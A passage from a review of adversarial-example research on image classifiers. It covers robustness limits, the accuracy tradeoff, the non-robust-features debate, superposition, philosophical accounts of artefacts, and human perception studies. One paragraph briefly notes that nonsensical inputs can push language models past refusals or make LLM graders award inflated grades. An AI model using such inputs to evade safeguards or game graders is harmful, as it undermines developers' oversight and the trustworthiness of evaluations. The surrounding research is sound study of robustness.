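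The third condition, that U must not be too large, is the one natural images are most likely to violate. Photographs fill only a thin part of the cube, as Tanay and Griffin pointed out, and even a very loose restriction makes U enormous. If a class were spread evenly over all CIFAR-sized images whose pixel values stay in the lower half of their range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee adversarial examples only for ε above roughly 18. For comparison, changing every value by 8/255 amounts to an L2 distance of 1.7.

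Like Tanay and Griffin, Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarged pictures of digits. They proved that the extra pixels do not change the fundamental limit, once the size of the perturbation is scaled to match. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes the classes less concentrated. They called the question in their title, whether adversarial examples are inevitable, "ill-posed". The limit depends on the images, the attacker and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

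*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists for some kind of data, at least one class must be concentrated in a very small part of the input space. People can usually recognise an object despite a slight perturbation, which suggests that natural images are concentrated in this way. The theorems therefore give little reason to think that robust image classifiers are impossible.

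### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Even if a robust classifier is possible, it might have to be less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) for an invented task with two labels, +1 and −1. The task has one strong clue, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each a random number whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak clues, each with a mean shifted by 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change each weak clue by 0.06 can shift the means equally far towards the wrong label.

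After such an attack, the strong clue usually points to the right label and all the weak ones to the wrong label. The classifier cannot tell this from an unaltered case in which the strong clue happens to be wrong, which occurs 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of those cases, so it must follow the weak clues in at least four-fifths of them. It will do the same under attack, where the weak clues are wrong, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy with and without an attack is part of the task.

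Real image collections may not contain such a conflict. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images of different classes are. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest such pair differs by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the usual perturbation bound of 0.031. The other three collections were also well separated, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images. They then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest member. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

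Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods, which produced networks that did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap.

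A good classifier may exist that a network cannot learn from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs tasks in which one fragile number reveals the label, while the remaining numbers determine it robustly but through an arbitrary rule. A learner soon finds the fragile number and reaches perfect test accuracy. To be robust, it would have to learn the arbitrary rule, which covers twice as many cases with each added dimension.

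Results so far fit the view of Tsipras and colleagues better than that of Yang and colleagues. *VanillaBench* found that every robust model it examined was less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary reference models, even when the architectures matched. But the gap has shrunk. The 2024 record holder is about one percentage point less accurate than the leaderboard's ordinary network, while the network by Mądry and colleagues was almost eight points less accurate. The best ordinary classifiers now get nearly 100% on CIFAR-10, so the record holder is still around six points behind them.

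### Newer models

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, scores how well an image matches a description. It learned from images paired with text rather than from a fixed list of labels, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found no sign that this gave it a sounder grasp of what pictures show. They started from random static and followed the gradient until CLIP scored the image as a far better match for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" than ordinary photographs usually achieve. The resulting images still looked like static and varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of a given kind of scene varied in about 20. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave similar figures.

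The images that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers accept as a given class also extend in nearly every dimension, about 3,060 out of 3,072. Across 18 classifiers, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, down to around 250 for the most robust, and a few of the images that these produced from static were recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks remain "nowhere near as robust as human vision", and conclude that they will not become robust until the images they accept as, say, a cat are as narrowly confined as real pictures of cats. That comparison is not quite fair to the networks, because a photograph of a cat with a little static added is still a cat to any person, so the images that people would accept also extend in every dimension. Still, the figures show how readily a network will accept static as a cat, and that even the best adversarial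 training has only reduced this.

Language models are harder to measure in this way because text has no obvious counterpart to a limit on pixel changes, and attackers often want something other than a wrong label, such as an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to have the same problem, with vast numbers of nonsensical inputs leading to any given output. Ganguli had already helped to show in 2024 that such inputs can make language models used as graders award better grades. Adversarial training is also less practical for models that already take a lot of computation to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They took the lack of a strong defence for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels as a sign that making large general-purpose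 models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

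## Are the features that networks use real patterns, noise or artefacts?

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat, which would make sense if it stops networks from using helpful clues. The task that Tsipras and colleagues invented contained such clues, which were useful in combination but easy for an attacker to reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues set out to show that ordinary photographs contain them too.

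They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and f has an average of zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has changed every image in the worst way the bound allows:

E[min over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + d)] > 0

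A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label, so a faint texture that predicts it as well as ears or a tail reduces the loss just as much.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10 and perturbed each training image until the network gave it a wrong label of their choice. They stored each perturbed image under that wrong label. The perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, too small for people to notice, so to a person the images looked mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

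One version of the experiment used random wrong labels. The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The other version moved every label to the next class on the list, so the pictures labelled "cat" looked like birds. A network that learned from the visible content would call birds cats and get almost nothing right, but this one got 43.7% right. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the network trained on random labels got 87.9% right and the one trained on shifted labels got 64.4%.

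Nothing in a picture of a bird except the perturbation had any particular connection with cats. The network later recognised real cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Accidental quirks of the first network would not have helped with new photographs.

### Removing the fragile patterns

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training set using an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's second-to-last layer responded almost as it did to the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Any features the network ignores should come from the randomly chosen image, which has no connection with the label. As a control, they rebuilt the training set the same way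 with an ordinarily trained network.

The table gives the accuracy on the usual CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited by L2 length:

| Training method and images | Unaltered | Attack up to 0.25 | Attack up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
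| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the first rebuilt set, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust network, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. Accuracy fell from 95.25% to 85.40%, but much of that loss may come from the rebuilding itself rather than from the removal of non-robust features. The control set kept those features, and accuracy still fell to 87.68%.

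If non-robust features belong to the data, they can also explain transfer. Networks trained on different photographs of the same kinds of things will learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will often do so in another. This would explain why the 2013 perturbations worked across networks trained on separate halves of the digit collection. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on the shifted-label pictures, which they had made with the network ResNet-50. The better a design learned from those pictures, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a network of the same design that had been trained in the ordinary way.

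### The replies in *Distill*

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments, with the researchers' replies. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that a network could learn from wrong labels even without perturbations, because the labels leak information from the network that produced them. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, each with the wrong label the network had given it. A new network trained on these unaltered images with those labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

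Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes as digits, so that a dress might be labelled "8". Another network, trained only on the clothes with these labels, then classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly. Wallace described both results as distillation, the transfer of learned information from one network to another.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the description but argued that useful features had passed between the networks. A half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog". A new network can learn the association from that mistake, and the association will often work for real frogs. This is a good answer about usefulness. But Wallace's pictures of clothes contained no digits, so a network can evidently pass on what it has learned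 about something through pictures that do not show it. His result leaves open whether the features that passed between the networks were the non-robust ones.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether robust features could explain these results. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and when the labels are random, a network can learn from even a faint trace of that feature. Goh trained a linear classifier on the perturbed pictures using only ten provably robust features. With random labels, it classified 23.5% of the ordinary test images correctly, so robust features explain part of the network's result with those labels. With shifted labels, its accuracy was only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The network's 43.7% with shifted labels is therefore the stronger evidence that non-robust features are useful.

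In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that carry no useful feature. At each step, his attack pushed one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten others on the right one. The perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of the ordinary test images correctly and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label, so it had learned from what the pictures visibly showed.

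Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can produce adversarial examples in a task that, he argued, has no non-robust features. Each image was all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear rule can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

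Engstrom and colleagues replied that their claim was that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs will not remove them all. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, despite the original paper's title. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer or teach a new network anything useful, which is what their explanation of transfer would predict.

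Nakkiran's results support that reply but also show that the contribution of non-robust features varies with the attack. With standard perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the network trained on shifted labels followed the visible content for 40.4% of the test images and the hidden pattern for 23.7%. With perturbations limited by L2 length, it followed the visible content for 27.3% and the hidden pattern for 33.2%.

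### Features that share neurons

A rival explanation looks at how networks store features. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. It works well when only a few features are active at once. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's reading for feature j is

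aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The second term is interference. Suppose a feature overlaps with 200 others by 0.05 each. If an ordinary image activates three of them at strength 1, they add 0.15 to the reading, which the network can cancel with a threshold. An attacker who activates all 200 at only 0.1 adds 1.0, as much as if the feature were present. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of features.

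Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, but they hesitated to apply this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and proposed that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 neurons and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more features and were mostly easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per neuron.

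Gorton and Lewis also propose that, in the experiments with wrong labels, a new network can learn from the perturbations because the perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful for classifying ordinary images.

The researchers could not alter superposition directly in a network that classifies photographs, so their evidence there is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few learned features at a time, on several versions of an ImageNet network. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, as one would expect if their features overlapped less. A repeated gradient attack also raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351.

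In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which they could control how much features overlapped. When the network had as many neurons as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When it had fewer, the attacks closely matched perturbations they had calculated from the overlaps. Whether attacks transferred between two networks depended on whether the networks arranged their features alike. About 5% transferred when the training data didn't determine the arrangement, and 98% did when correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same one.

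The results for photographs are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora, 2026) reports that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. The wider networks must therefore have had some other weakness, perhaps overlaps in earlier layers, which Stevinson and colleagues did not measure. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

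Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that it can increase a network's effective number of features while making the network more robust, if the task is simple and the network has capacity to spare. For harder tasks or smaller networks, the number fell. The increase contradicts the simple version of the theory, in which superposition causes adversarial vulnerability and robust networks must therefore have less of it.

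Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The set-up made this outcome likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2, well below the size of the permitted perturbation, so an attacker could outweigh any of them. Elimadi acknowledges that the idea still needs testing on real networks.

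### Artefacts as a third possibility

According to Ilyas and colleagues, a successful perturbation adds a faint version of something found in real photographs. If superposition is responsible, the network may instead be reacting to a by-product of how it stores features. The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already argued, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), that researchers were wrong to consider only real patterns and noise. Some of the features might be artefacts, by which he means systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. Lens flare in a photograph is an example.

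The Doppler effect is another of Buckner's examples. As a train approaches with its horn sounding, a bystander hears a higher pitch than the driver does, and a lower one once the train has passed. For a horn of frequency f on a train approaching at speed v, the bystander hears

f′ = f·c/(c − v),

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, a 400-hertz horn sounds like 438 hertz on the way in and 368 on the way out. A naive listener would conclude that the horn had changed its note. Someone who knows the formula can work out the train's speed from the shift, and weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way.

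The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what happens inside a network. A Fourier series builds a signal out of smooth waves. For a signal that jumps between −1 and +1, it is

(4/π)(sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …).

With five waves, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 beside each jump. With 125 waves, the peak is 25 times closer to the jump but still reaches about 1.18, and no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot reliably indicates that a jump is near, but it gives the wrong value for the signal. Buckner imagines doctors applying a Fourier series to a heart's electrical signal. The overshoot might help them pick out the phases of the heartbeat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious error. So whether to call the overshoot an unwanted artefact or useful evidence depends partly on the purpose.

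Neural networks do produce artefacts. Early generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator, left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to the way the networks enlarged images in overlapping steps, and reduced them by enlarging the images differently. Interference in superposition may also be an artefact, though Buckner was writing before Elhage and colleagues published their work. It arises because a limited number of neurons has to represent a larger number of features, much as the overshoot arises when a limited number of waves has to represent a jump.

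### Green, grue and features people cannot see

Non-robust features are useful on new photographs, but this leaves open whether science should rely on them. Buckner compares this question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, because t has not yet arrived, also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colours after t. Goodman asked why we are entitled to prefer the first claim.

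Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so we can't reject "grue" on that ground. Suppose we call something "bleen" if it is blue before t, or green after it. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before t, but bleen afterwards", which mentions a time too. Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classification, which may be a historical accident.

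W. V. Quine, another philosopher, replied that evolution shaped the habit. Some features stand out to us because tracking them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which gives us some reason to trust them. However, he expected scientists in mature fields to stop relying on this inherited sense of similarity and keep whatever features led to the best-confirmed theories.

Adversarial examples reopen the question because a network may begin with different features from ours. By definition, an adversarial perturbation leaves human judgement unchanged, so Buckner counts non-robust features as unnatural in Quine's sense. However, people can guess the machine's label for some adversarial images more often than by chance. Quine's argument gives us a reason to trust the features we notice, but it does not show that the others are unreliable. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, where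 most people have three, and can see contrasts in plumage that we cannot. Those contrasts are real and may help to explain mating displays. If non-robust features are like these contrasts, Buckner thinks Quine would probably have welcomed them into science.

Non-robust features work on images the network has not seen, but those images came from the same source as the training images. In Goodman's puzzle, they would be rather like further emeralds examined before t. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, studied what happens when conditions change. They repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images, and the new networks did much better than chance on all of them. On one collection of tissue images, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

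Blurring, compressing or otherwise degrading the tissue images reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 88.55% to 24.89%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell less, from 76.08% to 45.78%. Networks trained on non-robust features alone generally lost accuracy in much the same way as ordinary ones. These results suggest that non-robust features can predict labels well until conditions change, a weakness they share with the cues involved in shortcut learning. The evidence is limited because the images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the changes were artificial. Because the labels were random, robust features may also have leaked into the training images, as Goh found for CIFAR-10.

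Buckner's main scientific example, which he presents as speculation, is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For years, scientists predicted the shape with models of energy and force. People could understand these models, but their accuracy seemed to have reached a limit. By Buckner's count, DeepMind's network AlphaFold did better than such models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Later research suggested that networks might succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole chain. Buckner asks us to suppose that these fingerprints resemble non-robust features, because they are complex, spread out, predictive and beyond human understanding. Whether scientists should rely on them would then depend on whether they are artefacts and, if so, whether anyone understands where they come from.

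Buckner's evidence does not fully support the comparison. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by how easily an attacker can reverse it, and a pattern can be hard for people to grasp without being easy to reverse. Buckner cites nothing to show that a small perturbation would reverse the fingerprints. A pattern that is easy to reverse is also not necessarily impossible to understand. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes non-robust features that respond to small patterns entangled with robust ones, and argues that such features may be more interpretable than they appear. Still, Buckner's example shows how a science that relied on such patterns might predict very well without giving people the sense of understanding that many philosophers expect from an explanation.

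### How to tell an artefact from a real pattern

Buckner first proposes that researchers sort non-robust features into kinds and find out which network designs produce each kind. He starts from two constructions in Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). An "ensemble" adds up many fragile features that are useless or nearly so on their own but together predict the label, like the weak clues in Tsipras and colleagues' task. A "containment" mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one.

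Tanay and Griffin's rule "a + 10b > 0" works like a containment, because only a is useful for prediction, while b just gives an attacker something to manipulate. Buckner regards containments as unwanted artefacts, since the robust part would predict just as well by itself, but he thinks science might keep ensembles. However, he describes ensembles as robust, whereas Goh built them as examples of non-robust features.

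Containments, the clearest candidates for artefacts in Goh's scheme, cannot explain the shifted-label result. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack on a containment would change only its useless part. The useful part would stay the same and be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on such pictures would fail on ordinary ones. The networks that succeeded on ordinary pictures therefore did not learn from containments.

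Buckner next suggests triangulation, which he borrows from sociology. Researchers would apply many different methods to the same data and treat a feature as more likely to be real if it keeps appearing. The features found by Ilyas and colleagues pass a modest version of this test, since five network designs learned from perturbations made with one of them. But these designs may be too similar for their agreement to be strong evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that the features came from supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples, so networks trained without labels would provide a more independent check.

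Agreement can also mislead, because an artefact can appear in every network that has the same limitation. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the adversarial examples existed only because the networks had too few neurons, yet 98% of the examples transferred between networks when the data pushed every network towards the same arrangement of features. Triangulation therefore works only if the methods differ in whatever produces the artefact, and Buckner concedes that researchers do not yet know what to vary.

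Better evidence would come from changing the suspected cause while keeping the images the same. If a feature disappears when researchers alter one step of the processing, and an independent measurement finds nothing in the scene that corresponds to it, the feature is very probably an artefact of that step. The work on checkerboard patterns came close to this standard, because researchers identified the cause and reduced the patterns by changing it. Stevinson and colleagues did something similar in their artificial task, where giving the network enough neurons eliminated the adversarial examples. But their photograph classifiers remained easy to fool after they widened the narrow layer, so they did not show the same effect for photographs.

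Some artefacts may already be in the images before the network receives them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* describes another type of non-robust feature, which responds to predictive patterns that are artefacts of the dataset. Changing the network would not remove such a pattern from the images, but photographing the same objects with different equipment might. The medical results cannot show whether the networks used artefacts or real patterns, because blurring and compression could destroy either traces left by the scanner or real fine detail in the tissue.

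Nobody appears to have traced a non-robust feature of an ordinary photograph classifier to its source and made it disappear in this way, so Buckner's proposal is still a hypothesis about these features. In the meantime, he suggests judging them by several standards, including precision, accuracy, fit with existing theory and how well they hold up when conditions change, so that gains on some can make up for a loss of human understanding. Users of a classifier still lack the kind of knowledge that weather forecasters have about Doppler shifts, which forecasters can correct for because they know how the shifts arise.

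## Are people fooled in the same way?

People misjudge what they see fairly often, yet we usually grant that they know a panda when they see one. If the changes that fool networks also fooled people, being easy to fool would not by itself show that a network lacks knowledge. This argument from human parity depends on whether the same changes do fool people, which researchers have been testing since 2018.

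The newest test suggests that people and networks are not fooled in the same way, even when the networks withstand attacks unusually well. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that the two labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Because they used a generator instead of changing pixels directly, the pictures contained object-like forms, though some were hard to describe. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 168 pictures each, so guessing would give 50%.

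On the pictures designed against it, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. By contrast, the majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Agreement with the networks stayed near 50% even for pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way.

The test's design makes these scores look worse for the networks than they are. The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. Still, a network that divided up the pictures as people do could have scored about 86%, with the others scoring lower, and none scored that high.

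A better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training only controls how a network labels images close to its training photographs, and these pictures could be far from any photograph.

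### Small changes, with and without a time limit

The usual definition of an adversarial example requires that a person's label stay the same, so by that definition no adversarial example can fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoided this problem by treating the judgement of a person with unlimited time as correct and testing people who saw the images only briefly.

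The researchers relied on transfer from networks to people. They built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and added a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 on the 255-step scale. People could notice these changes, but generally gave the same answer as they would have without them if they had unlimited time to look.

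Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of masking patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones. To check whether the perturbations just spoiled the picture, the researchers also added them upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. In another test, neither label was correct; for example, people had to label an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" as either "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than the 50% expected by chance.

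The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down perturbations. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations had a success rate of 57% to 89% against two networks they were not designed to fool.

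Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why people with more time were not fooled. The visual cortex has many feedback connections, and these may protect people who have more than a glimpse in which to use them. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations, because those built against networks without feedback do not work on a visual system that uses it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

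Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used perturbations of 2 to 16 steps. In one experiment, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph. For example, they were shown an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With the smallest perturbations, 52% of their choices matched the networks' predictions, where chance was 50%. The figure was 85.3% for a network that had not been used to build the perturbations. People's choices also changed when they were asked about the other label, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

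That is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity, but people were far from fooled. When asked only to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even with the largest of these perturbations. They still saw an omelette, whereas a network given such a picture will often change its answer.

### Pictures made with robust networks

Perturbations change people's answers much more when they are made with an adversarially trained network than with an ordinary one. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 30. Those made with an ordinary network had hardly any effect. With those made using an adversarially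 trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time.

Short viewing times do not explain this, because the disruption was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. People also needed perturbations only about twice as large as a second robust network did to be disrupted by the same amount.

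However, an L2 length of 30 is large by the standards of most attacks. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, it changes each by about 0.077, or 11 times the panda's bound. A change that large, computed using a robust network, can add recognisable parts of a new animal to the picture. If most people then see a crab where there was a dog, it is hard to say that they are wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues met the same difficulty with CIFAR-10, where some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Gaziv and colleagues showed that pictures people see as quite different animals can have surprisingly similar pixel values, but this does not establish that people misjudge those pictures.

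### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, the psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could predict networks' mistakes. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to work out its labels. Many were "fooling" images, meaning patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. One was a golden blob that AlexNet labelled a "bagel". Around 200 people took part in each experiment, except the last, which had 400.

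Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people beat chance, which was between 81% and 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this says little about how often people and networks agree. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, anyone who matched the network twice counted as beating chance. They calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing with it. Their figures for average agreement are much less impressive:

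| Pictures and choices | People analysed | Share who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: the network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: the network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
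| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine wrong digits to choose from | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise: two labels | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading surfaces: two labels | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Average agreement is above chance in every row, but none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures.

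Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses by ruling out labels that plainly did not fit. They tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels for each, so chance was 25%. The network had chosen from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence, and had labelled one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, a "volcano". When the three wrong labels were random, 100 people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", shared some visible feature with the pattern, another 100 people agreed 28.5% of the time.

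Agreement also depended heavily on the picture. For the same ten labels, people scored well above chance on the patterns that most resembled the named object and below chance on those that least resembled it, although the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues generated new static images and asked people which of three matched a label. People did no better than chance, overall or on any single image. Choosing images that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks did not help. People did slightly worse than chance on those images when the wrong labels named similar-looking objects.

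So most of the above-chance agreement looks like good guessing. The guesses draw on something people share with the network, since an orange curve is evidence for "volcano" for both. But people find that the curve fits a lighter about as well, while for the network it is enough to decide on "volcano". The researchers hand-picked the similar-looking labels to make the task hard, so 28.5% is not a general measure of how far people and networks agree. Zhou and Firestone accepted that their task might test reasoning more than perception, but doubted that the distinction applies to networks.

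They also argued that some of the networks' strange answers might not be real mistakes. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can tell the difference, but a classifier has to pick a label from its list and cannot answer that a blob merely resembles a bagel. This fits Firestone's broader distinction between performance and competence, which *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes. A system may have an ability but still do badly on a task because of how researchers set it up.

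The argument is strongest for patterns that show no object, because every label on the list is then wrong. It is much weaker for the panda, because "panda" was on GoogLeNet's list and the network still labelled the image "gibbon".

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in that picture. They thought the reason might be that human eyes and computer screens can lose such faint changes before they reach the brain. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail after changes that people see easily, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. The later experiment with omelettes partly supports them. Changes of only two steps slightly biased people's choices, so the eye does not filter out everything that small.

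### Texture and shape

Networks may also look at different things. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. Given a cat with an elephant's skin, the network ResNet-50 answered "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Its next choices were a lemur called an indri and a black swan, which left almost nothing for any kind of cat. People shown such pictures relied far more on shape. The usual score is

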